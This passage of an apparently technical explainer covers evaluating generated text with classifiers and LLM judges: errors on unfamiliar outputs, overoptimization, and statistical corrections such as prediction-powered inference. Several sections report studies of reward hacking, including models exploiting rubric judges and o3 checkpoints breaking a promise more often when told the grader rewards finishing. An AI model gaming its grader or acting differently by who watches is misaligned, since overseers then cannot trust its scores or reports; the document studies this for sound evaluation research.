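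Human ratings show a similar pattern, though. The researchers had the classifiers rank 1.7 million candidate facts from Wikipedia, divided into thirds by distance from the training data, then rated the top 100 in each third by hand on a five-point scale. The neural network's top choices averaged 2.47 in the nearest third and 1.41 in the farthest, while the factorized model's fell only from 2.58 to 2.26. Candidates far from the training data may be false more often to begin with, but anyone filtering with the neural network would get worse facts either way.

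The original test set was also unusually easy. Jastrzębski and colleagues checked its facts against the training data by hand and classed 87% as minor rewordings of training facts, compared with 19% in a sample of the Wikipedia candidates.

#### COMET's classifier score

A year later, Bosselut and colleagues used another team's classifier to score the facts that COMET completed. They considered it a strong substitute for human judgement because it was 92.5% accurate, but that accuracy was measured on the same easy test set. The classifier accepted 95.25% of COMET's facts, and people accepted 91.69%.

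The classifier's figures differ slightly from people's, and the direction of the difference varies between models. The classifier's figure was almost 6 points too high for a version of COMET without pretraining (89.25% against 83.49%) and 3 points too low for an older type of neural network (60.83% against 63.86%), so no fixed correction would suit both. The classifier still ranked the five models in the study almost exactly as people did, reversing only two versions of COMET that were less than half a point apart on either measure.

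Bosselut and colleagues raised the possibility that "adversarial generations", outputs that the classifier wrongly rates as valid, explained COMET's high score. They had not trained COMET against the classifier, so any such outputs would have arisen by accident. The score may also have been high because COMET and the classifier both learned from ConceptNet, so COMET would tend to generate phrases typical of the database and the classifier would tend to accept them.

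#### Why novelty scores make this worse

Distance from a classifier's training data is a form of corpus novelty, so a metric that rewards corpus novelty gives the highest scores to outputs the classifier judges least reliably. Token novelty is less closely related to that distance. "At a BBQ" shares no content words with "setting a fire", but any training set of everyday circumstances will include something similar. Still, long outputs with many new words can include more unusual content, and choosing the highest-scoring outputs favours them.

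A small rise in errors on unfamiliar text can therefore change the combined score a great deal. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are familiar and have three new words each, while the other 200 are unfamiliar and have eight each. People would reject 200 of the familiar outputs and 100 of the unfamiliar ones. If the classifier wrongly passes 5% of those familiar outputs and 30% of those unfamiliar ones, 10 familiar and 30 unfamiliar outputs pass by mistake. Under a validity gate, the unfamiliar ones account for 240 of the 270 new words wrongly credited, although unfamiliar text makes up only a fifth of all outputs.

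### Filtering and scoring with the same classifier

Selection causes a different problem, which can arise even with familiar content. Suppose a classifier passes 450 of 500 valid outputs and 100 of 500 invalid ones. People would accept 82% of the outputs that pass, up from 50% before filtering. But if a model learns to write text just like the outputs that passed, the same classifier will pass nearly all of it. Filtering again with that classifier won't help, because the remaining errors are the ones it can't detect.

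Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels of moral circumstances that GPT-3 had generated. They used it to filter GPT-3's output, then trained a much smaller student model on what remained. Later students learned from earlier students' output, filtered by the same classifier. The researchers then evaluated all the models with both the classifier and human raters.

| Model | Pass rate | Average classifier score | Human validity rate |
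|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 0.69 | 56% |
| First student, unfiltered data | 60% | 0.68 | 51% |
| First student, filtered data | 68% | 0.75 | 54% |
| After one further round | 75% | 0.80 | 60% |
| After two further rounds | 79% | 0.83 | 62% |
| Final student | 86% | 0.88 | 71% |

By pass rate, the first student trained on filtered data was 15 points better than GPT-3. Human raters found it slightly worse.

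Filtering explains only part of this disagreement. The student trained on unfiltered data already had a pass rate 9 points above its human validity rate. Filtering that data raised the pass rate by 8 points and human validity by 3, widening the gap to 14. The initial 9-point gap may be another case of unfamiliar content, because the classifier had learned from GPT-3's mistakes and a smaller model probably makes different ones.

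Even those last figures are uncertain, because with 1,000 rated outputs per model, the margin of error on the difference between two human validity rates would be about 4 points. When the researchers had each student generate ten circumstances per request by random sampling, filtering raised the average number that passed by 0.77 and the number that people accepted by 0.70, so nearly all of the apparent gain was real.

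The size of the disagreement also depends on the threshold. GPT-3's pass rate was 3 points below its human validity rate, while the final student's was 15 points above, a difference of 18 points. The average classifier score, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 13 points above the human validity rate for GPT-3 and 17 points above for the final student, a difference of 4 points. GPT-3's pass rate may have been close to its human validity rate partly because of where the researchers set the threshold.

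#### Did the method work?

Human ratings confirm that the method produced a better model. From the first filtered student to the final one, human-rated validity rose by 17 points and the classifier's pass rate by 18. But the classifier overstated the final student's lead over GPT-3, which was 33 points in pass rate and 15 in human-rated validity.

The paper's comparison with GPT-4 is much weaker because it relies on the classifier alone. The classifier passed 86% of the final student's circumstances and 77% of GPT-4's, but people accepted only 71% of the student's. If the classifier also overrated GPT-4 by 15 points, the student would still be 9 points ahead. But if it underrated GPT-4 by 3 points, as it did GPT-3, people would accept about 80% of GPT-4's circumstances, and the student would be behind. There is no good reason to assume the errors were equal, because only the student had learned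 from text that this classifier selected.

### What stronger selection does

Rao and colleagues ran only a few rounds of filtering. Reinforcement learning can adjust a model to its scorer over hundreds or thousands of steps, and with enough steps, the outputs can get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but people usually see an improvement only at first.

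*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed the effect with real human judgements. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, then optimized language models against it. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until reward was negatively correlated with human preference. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

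Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline more precisely. They used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute for people, because human labels would have cost too much, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then sampled $n$ answers to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score $R$ of the selected answers followed

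$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data. The gold score is highest at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples, the gain falls to 0.66, even though the selected answer's proxy score has kept rising.

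#### Noise and distance

Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why the proxy and gold scores separate. One is random error. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the share of any increase in proxy score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

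If the noise has half the variance of quality, two thirds of the increase is real. Selection then improves the answers less than it appears to, but more selection never makes them worse.

The researchers think the actual decline happened mainly because selection moved the answers away from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Strong selection can therefore cause the first problem, unfamiliar content, even if the original outputs were familiar.

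More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on how much true quality can improve when a model learns from $M$ comparisons between answers:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed change in the model's behaviour, measured as a divergence from its original output (the square of $d$ above). $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. With $p=0.01$ and no tight limit on $K$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and 100,000 allow at most 3.9. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted form, although they again used a large reward model instead of people.

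Correcting for length doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The correction changed the balance between optimization and quality but did not reduce overoptimization, and might have made it worse.

#### Recent models and graders

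The same pattern appears with prompted judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model was rewarded for each one the judge marked as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

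With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly earned credit that stronger judges considered undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a more accurate training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge helped a great deal but still made errors that the model could benefit from.

In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases, the training judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A validity classifier that made this kind of error would accept "The mayor closed the bridge to punish the shopkeepers." The proportions of different errors barely changed during training, so the model mostly produced more of the same kinds of errors.

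Models can also learn to take the grader into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the grader and the company's leadership preferred. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task and the leadership valued honesty; the other set reversed this. The models then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

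A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behavior had become more sensitive to which grader the documents described.

These were coding tasks, so they don't show how a model would treat a validity classifier. But they weaken one reassurance in the older work. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. A model that reasons about its grader could look for rare classifier errors that a model finding errors only by chance may miss.

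### When the raters disagree

A classifier that disagrees with the majority of raters is not always wrong. If two raters accept a circumstance and one rejects it, a classifier that rejects it still agrees with one of the three. How often raters agree with each other is therefore a useful baseline for how often the classifier agrees with them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model agreed with people's preferences between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

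Test sets often leave out the hardest cases. Rao and colleagues tested their classifier only on circumstances that all three raters had labelled the same way, and it was 86% accurate. If the raters disagreed on a third of real outputs and the classifier matched the majority on 65% of those, its overall accuracy would be 79%. About three quarters of their labelled circumstances were valid, so on a test set with the same mix, a classifier that labelled everything valid would be about 75% accurate.

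In their later human evaluation, all three raters agreed 57% of the time, and at least two agreed 82% of the time. These figures must be based on more than two possible answers, because with only two, at least two of the three raters would always agree. Raters could say that a circumstance changed the moral judgement "significantly" or "slightly", and both counted as valid, so some of the recorded disagreement was probably about degree rather than validity.

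How researchers asked the question may also have mattered. People accepted about three quarters of GPT-3's circumstances when labelling data for the classifier, but only 56% in the later evaluation, which offered different answer choices. The samples and raters may have differed too. The classifier learned from the more generous labels, which could help explain why its average score exceeded the human validity rate for every model.

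Random disagreement among raters cannot easily explain why the gap between the classifier's pass rate and human validity changed between models. Raters answered the same question about both models, but the pass rate was 3 points below human validity for GPT-3 and 14 points above it for the first student. A bias that raters share is harder to detect, because the labels from a classifier that learns it will match theirs. Rao and colleagues warn that their data and models probably reflect Western views, so raters from another culture might reject outputs that both the classifier and the original raters accept.

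### Checking for these failures

#### Results by novelty

A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on novel text, so researchers should sort their human-labelled test outputs into bands and report accuracy for each one. They can sort by distance from the classifier's training examples to find problems with unfamiliar content. They should also sort by the novelty or length score used in the combined metric, because errors on high-scoring outputs distort that metric most.

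Within each band, separate error rates for valid and invalid outputs are more useful than F1, which can change with the share of valid outputs even when both error rates stay the same.

The most novel band usually needs extra labels. If a random sample of 300 outputs is split into thirds by novelty, the most novel third has only 100, and people might reject 20 of those. If the classifier wrongly passes four of the 20, its error rate on rejected outputs is 20%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Labelling more of the novel outputs reduces the margin, but the researcher must then weight the bands by their true sizes to calculate an overall rate.

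Automatic distances are only a rough guide to which outputs are unfamiliar. The distance used by Jastrzębski and colleagues correlated with human ratings of novelty at 0.22 to 0.47, and it worked poorly for rare words and long phrases. To get those ratings, the researchers retrieved the five nearest training facts for each test fact and judged whether the closest was a rewording, a related fact or neither. A researcher could do the same for a few dozen outputs in an afternoon.

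#### Fresh labels after each round

A classifier that agreed with people about one model's output may not agree with them about the next model's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the word-overlap metric ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the original models. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

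After each round of filtering or training, researchers should have people rate a random sample of the new model's outputs, then compare the share that passes the classifier with the share that people rate as valid. If the classifier's pass rate rises while the human validity rate stays flat, further rounds are probably exploiting the classifier. Researchers can also add the new labels to the classifier's training data, as long as they keep some for testing. Rao and colleagues instead used the same classifier throughout, trained only on GPT-3's circumstances.

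Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds, each with fresh labels, cover the same total distance $d$ as one long round, their formula predicts an increase in the gold score of

$$\beta d\ln k.$$

The first few rounds of new labels are the most valuable, because going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This comes from a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not an experiment, and it applies only to the decline caused by text unlike the training data. By the same calculation, retraining does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise.

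#### Separate classifiers

Researchers can also filter with one classifier and evaluate with another. In the earlier example, 450 of the 550 outputs that passed the filter were valid. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would pass 405 of those and 20 of the 100 invalid ones. It would pass 77% of the outputs overall, which is much closer to the 82% that were valid than the first classifier's 100%.

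The two classifiers' mistakes won't be fully independent, especially if both learned from the same labels or started from the same language model. Training them on separate labelled outputs and starting from different models should reduce the overlap. Filtering with several classifiers may also help, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found for reward models, but the evaluation still needs a classifier that wasn't used for filtering.

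In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check during training. They rewarded a model with scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The second judge cost 20 times as much, so using it at every step would have been impractical.

Both scores rose at first. The second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. Consistent strictness or leniency would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot explain why one curve fell while the other rose. A single comparison at the end of training would have shown a large gap but missed that the second judge's score had been higher at step 240. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second judge's own errors might have changed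 as the model changed, so the decline in its score does not prove that people would have seen the model get worse.

The researchers also reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. This raised the second judge's score late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions, but the scores still declined from their peaks.

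Researchers can test whether a check would catch exploitation by giving a judge a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds biases to a judge and tracks how a model exploits them during training. For a validity classifier, the added fault might be a preference for long outputs, and a useful check should show a growing gap between the classifier's pass rate and the share of outputs that people judge valid.

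If two classifiers share a labelling rule, the second cannot reveal a fault in that rule. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three strong judges compare a trained model's medical answers with the original model's, once with the grading criteria and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less relevant, less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

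Some human raters should judge outputs without the labelling rule, for example by choosing which of two outputs they would rather have received. Their choices can show that the rule rewards the wrong thing, even when every classifier applies it correctly.

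## How to correct classifier scores with a small human sample

A classifier's pass rate can be well above or below the human validity rate. To correct for this, researchers can run the classifier on every output, have people label a random sample of a few hundred, and use those labels to estimate the difference and adjust the classifier's average. The same methods work for prompted judges, which most of the recent papers study.

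In this invented example, a model has written 100,000 circumstances, and a classifier has accepted or rejected each one. If people could rate them all, they would get the following results.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier accepts** | 66% | 20% | 86% |
| **Classifier rejects** | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| **Total** | 71% | 29% | 100% |

The four figures inside the table are made up, but the totals match the 86% pass rate and 71% human validity rate of Rao and colleagues' final student. The researcher knows only the pass rate and wants to estimate the human validity rate.

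### Correcting with error rates

One method uses two properties of the classifier. *Sensitivity* is the share of valid outputs that it accepts (the same as recall), here 66/71, or 0.93. *Specificity* is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects, here 9/29, or 0.31. Let $V$ be the human validity rate and $P$ the pass rate. Every accepted output is either a valid one that the classifier rightly accepts or an invalid one that it wrongly accepts, so

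$$P=V\,\text{Se}+(1-V)(1-\text{Sp}).$$

Solving for $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{P+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In the invented case it gives $(0.86+0.31-1)/(0.93+0.31-1)$, which is 0.71.

The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often. Here it is 0.24, so dividing by it makes any error in the numerator about four times larger.

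Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction because it still works when the share of valid outputs differs between the labelled sample and the outputs under test. In one simulation, they kept a judge's error rates fixed and tested it on a set in which half the answers were correct. Of the methods they compared, only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased as the share of correct answers in the labelled sample varied from 25% to 75%.

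#### Borrowed error rates

The correction requires the classifier's error rates to be the same on the outputs being scored as on the outputs where they were measured. Suppose the researcher skips the labelling and uses a specificity of 0.60 measured on another model's outputs. The formula then gives $(0.86+0.60-1)/(0.93+0.60-1)$, or 0.87, which is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected 0.86. The estimate is high because a classifier that rejected 60% of invalid outputs could pass 86% of all outputs only if most of them were valid.

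The classifier's error rates probably change from one model to another. If they were constant, the difference between two models' pass rates would be $J$ times the difference between their human validity rates, and so could be no larger than that difference, because $J$ can't exceed 1. But the pass rate rose by more than human validity did between GPT-3 and Rao and colleagues' final student, so the error rates must have changed.

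*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the worse model look better. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key, but 12 to 13 points behind according to the judges' raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 22 to 33 points, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

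The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler shows that the bias from sharing error rates grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is largest for weak judges.

Comparing the two values of $J$ first is useful but not sufficient. On maths questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the judges' values of $J$ did not clearly differ between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

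### Correcting with the average difference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the error rates. It measures how far the classifier's verdicts differ from people's on average, then adds that difference to the pass rate. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier accepts output $i$ and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the same for people. With $T$ outputs in total and a random sample $L$ of $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

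$$\hat V=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}c_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}(h_i-c_i).$$

In the invented case, the first term is 0.86. The second averages $0.05-0.20$, or −0.15, so the estimate averages 0.71.

Because the labelled outputs are a random sample, the classifier's average on them differs from its average on all the outputs only by chance. The two classifier terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the human average. A bad classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method also works if $c_i$ is a score between 0 and 1, whereas the error-rate correction needs yes-or-no verdicts.

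#### The tuned weight

Rearranging the formula, and adding a weight $\lambda$, shows what the classifier contributes:

$$\hat V_\lambda=\bar h_L+\lambda\,(\bar c_{\text{all}}-\bar c_L).$$

Here $\bar h_L$ is the share of labelled outputs that people accept. The bracket compares the classifier's pass rate on all outputs with its pass rate on the labelled sample. If the sample's rate is higher, its outputs are probably a little better than usual, so the formula lowers $\bar h_L$ to compensate.

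A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight that makes the estimate least variable. When $T$ is much larger than $n$, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_\lambda)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(c)-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(h,c)}{n},$$

which is smallest at

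$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)}.$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, this weight is the share of accepted outputs that are valid minus the share of rejected outputs that are valid. In the invented case, that is 66/86 minus 5/14, or 0.41. If the sample's share of accepted outputs is one percentage point too high, its human average rises by about 0.41 percentage points.

The original method uses a weight of 1, so it overcorrects here. By the variance formula, a weight of 1 gives a lower variance than using the labels alone only if $\lambda^{*}$ is above one half.

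#### One sample worked through

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen circumstances. People and the classifier both accept 141, only the classifier accepts 37, only people accept 9, and both reject 13. In total, people accept 150 of the 200, or 75%. The classifier accepts 178, or 89%, which is 3 points above its pass rate on all the outputs.

| Method | Weight in this sample | Estimate | Standard error |
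|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 75% | 0.032 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1 | 72% | 0.034 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.38 | 74% | 0.030 |
| Error-rate correction | 5 | 60% | 0.097 |

The standard errors measure how much each estimate would typically vary across repeated samples of 200 from the invented case. The untuned estimate happens to be closest to the true 71% in this sample, but the tuned estimate is the most accurate on average over many samples.

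The tuned estimate is easy to calculate by hand. In the sample, people accepted 141 of the 178 outputs that the classifier accepted, and 9 of the 22 that it rejected. Weighting those two shares by the classifier's known totals of 86% accepted and 14% rejected gives 74%.

The table includes the error-rate correction because, as Fiedler points out, it is the same formula with a weight of $1/J$. In this sample, sensitivity is 0.94 and specificity is 0.26, so $J$ is 0.20 and the weight is 5. The correction therefore subtracts 5 times the 3-point difference in pass rates, or 15 points, as if the whole difference came from better outputs, although most of it is chance.

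Its standard error comes from a different formula. With $n_1$ valid and $n_0$ invalid outputs in the labelled sample, and very many outputs overall, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{V^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-V)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{n_0}\right].$$

A random sample of 200 contains, on average, 142 valid outputs and 58 invalid ones, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.097. The estimate could easily be 19 points too high or too low, so the researcher would do much better to ignore the classifier.

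Lee and colleagues reduce this variance by choosing how many valid and invalid outputs to label. That would help little here, because the best split of 200 labels, about 115 valid and 85 invalid, lowers the standard error only to 0.093. The researcher would also have to label about 290 random outputs to find 85 invalid ones.

### Which correction to use

If the labels are a random sample of the outputs under test, tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, the tuned version has the lowest variance and the error-rate correction has a higher variance than even the untuned version. Maximum likelihood, which fits the validity rate and both error rates together, does as well as the tuned version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*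 (2026) develops a constrained form of maximum likelihood that can also account for error rates that vary between kinds of output.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes as human labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the untuned method. The error-rate correction's intervals averaged 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to tell us much about a win rate.

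But the tuned method may not have helped much either. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the standard formula for that many votes gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The judges were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and therefore seem to have added no precision to the human votes.

The error-rate correction can beat human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, and more when the validity rate is far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. The correction is mainly useful when the labelled set has a different share of valid outputs from the set being scored, and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same on both.

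### How many labels a classifier can save

The tuned method's advantage depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the classifier's verdicts and people's. Putting the best weight into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\lambda^{*}})\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

The variance falls by a share of $\rho^2$, so $n$ labels are worth as much as a larger number without the classifier:

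$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-n/T\right)}.$$

In the invented case, $\rho$ is 0.31 and $\rho^2$ is 0.10, so combining the classifier scores with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 222 labels alone would. Scoring more outputs with the classifier doesn't increase this small gain, because the extra scores make the classifier's pass rate more precise but don't measure how often people disagree with the classifier.

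*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule in which using the classifier reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. Estimating a validity rate of 71% to within 5 percentage points takes about 316 human labels without a classifier and 285 with the invented one. A classifier with a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 would reduce that to 190.

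Reaching 0.4 would require a much stricter classifier. If sensitivity stayed at 0.93, specificity would have to rise from 0.31 to about 0.67, which would raise agreement with people from 75% to 85%.

A classifier can agree with people often without reducing the number of human labels needed. Suppose people accept 90% of outputs and a useless classifier accepts a random 90%. The two agree 82% of the time and the classifier's pass rate is exactly right, but the correlation $\rho$ between their decisions is zero. Checking that the pass rate is right takes as many human labels as estimating the human validity rate directly.

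#### The limit of two

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that no unbiased method can do better than the tuned correction when labels and verdicts are yes-or-no and the labelled outputs are a simple random sample. A judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

They then showed that a judge can at most double the value of the labels if it is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, because $\rho^2$ is then at most one half. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time can't save more than half the labels needed to evaluate a model that is right 85% of the time.

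The invented case doesn't meet the condition, because the classifier agrees with people on 75% of outputs and only 71% of the model's outputs are valid. A more general version of the result allows a factor of up to $2/\varepsilon$ when the classifier makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model. Here $\varepsilon$ is 25/29, so the limit is about 2.3. The actual factor is 1.11, so a classifier can fall well below the limit.

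The savings in the experiments were modest too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.

Using a judge's probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict consistently helped on MMLU. The limit matters less where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialised evaluator. A validity classifier might qualify on both counts, since recognising that shipping invoices have nothing to do with a fire is easier than thinking of a good circumstance. Whether a particular classifier qualifies depends on its measured correlation with human judgments.

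#### Savings in practice

Researchers first tried this kind of correction on generated text with much weaker metrics. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used automatic scores to reduce the number of human ratings needed for news summaries. With a better metric, each rating was worth 1.16 ratings used alone, up from 1.03. Changing the question people answered raised this value from 1.06 to 1.15, so a clearer human task can help about as much as a better metric.

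Current judges don't guarantee a large gain either. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used language models to judge occupational tasks and found that combining their scores with human labels improved precision only slightly. Recalibrating the scores first gave no consistent further improvement.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, where 200 labels are worth about 333 in theory. He considers a judge with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2 too poor to use. The invented classifier is below that threshold, at 0.10. The gain, equivalent to 22 extra labels, might still be useful if the classifier has already scored everything for another purpose, but it wouldn't justify building one.

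### Correcting a combined score

Prediction-powered inference can correct any average, including a combined measure of validity and informativeness. For a validity gate, $c_i$ becomes the number of new words counted when the classifier judges validity, and $h_i$ becomes the number that would be counted if people judged it.

In the earlier example of 800 familiar outputs and 200 unfamiliar ones with more new words, if the classifier also passes every valid output, the gated average is 2.87 new words per output, compared with 2.60 under human verdicts. The mean difference in the labelled sample would be about −0.27, and adding it to the classifier's average corrects the score.

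The same labels are less informative about the combined score than about the validity rate. With very many outputs in the same proportions, 200 labels used with the classifier would be as informative as about 1,100 labels alone for the validity rate, and about 600 for the combined score. The classifier's mistakes mostly fall on outputs with many new words, so they add more noise to the combined score than to the validity rate.

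### Choosing the human sample

The labelled outputs should be a random sample of everything the classifier scored. A researcher who labelled only the outputs that passed would learn how many of those are valid, but not how many valid outputs the classifier rejected. Labelling only outputs that look doubtful would make the average difference too large. Extra labels for the most novel outputs are fine if the researcher weights them as described earlier.

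The human-labelled outputs must not have been used to build the classifier or judge. Arawjo counts even reading through disagreements and adjusting the prompt as contamination. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* describes an extreme case, in which someone recalibrates the scores on the labelled items and then measures the remaining difference on the same items. That difference is zero by construction, so the correction can't detect any error.

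#### How many labels

For an average, Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and his software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. These minimums are needed for the statistics to work properly, but they don't make an estimate precise. Thirty labels alone would give a margin of error of about 16 points in the invented case. More complicated questions can need more labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that corrections for regression coefficients became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

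With few labels, the tuned weight is itself unreliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues said that their method always improves on using the labels alone, but their proof is for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact variance for small ones. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if

$$\rho>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

At the invented case's correlation of 0.31, that takes about 13 labels. The exact number would differ for yes-or-no labels.

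Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the average tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this. The researcher splits the labels into halves, calculates the weight on one half and uses it to estimate the average on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting raises the minimum number of labels in the invented case to about 25, which matters little with a sample of 200.

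#### Several outputs for one input

Labels are less informative when several come from the same action. Some actions are easier to write good circumstances for than others, so the circumstances for one action tend to be valid or invalid together. If the correlation within an action is 0.2, labelling ten circumstances for each of 20 actions gives as much information as about 71 independent labels ($200/(1+9\times0.2)$). Labelling one circumstance for each of 200 actions avoids this loss. If whole groups are easier to label, the group should be the unit for both sampling and the standard error, as in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*.

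#### Several raters for one output

Random mistakes by raters can bias a validity rate. If the true rate is 71% and each rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, single ratings will give a rate of about 67%, because there are more valid outputs to mislabel than invalid ones. A majority vote of three independent raters would give about 70%. Collecting three ratings per output can therefore be better than rating three times as many outputs once, which would reduce sampling error but not this bias.

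#### Comparing models

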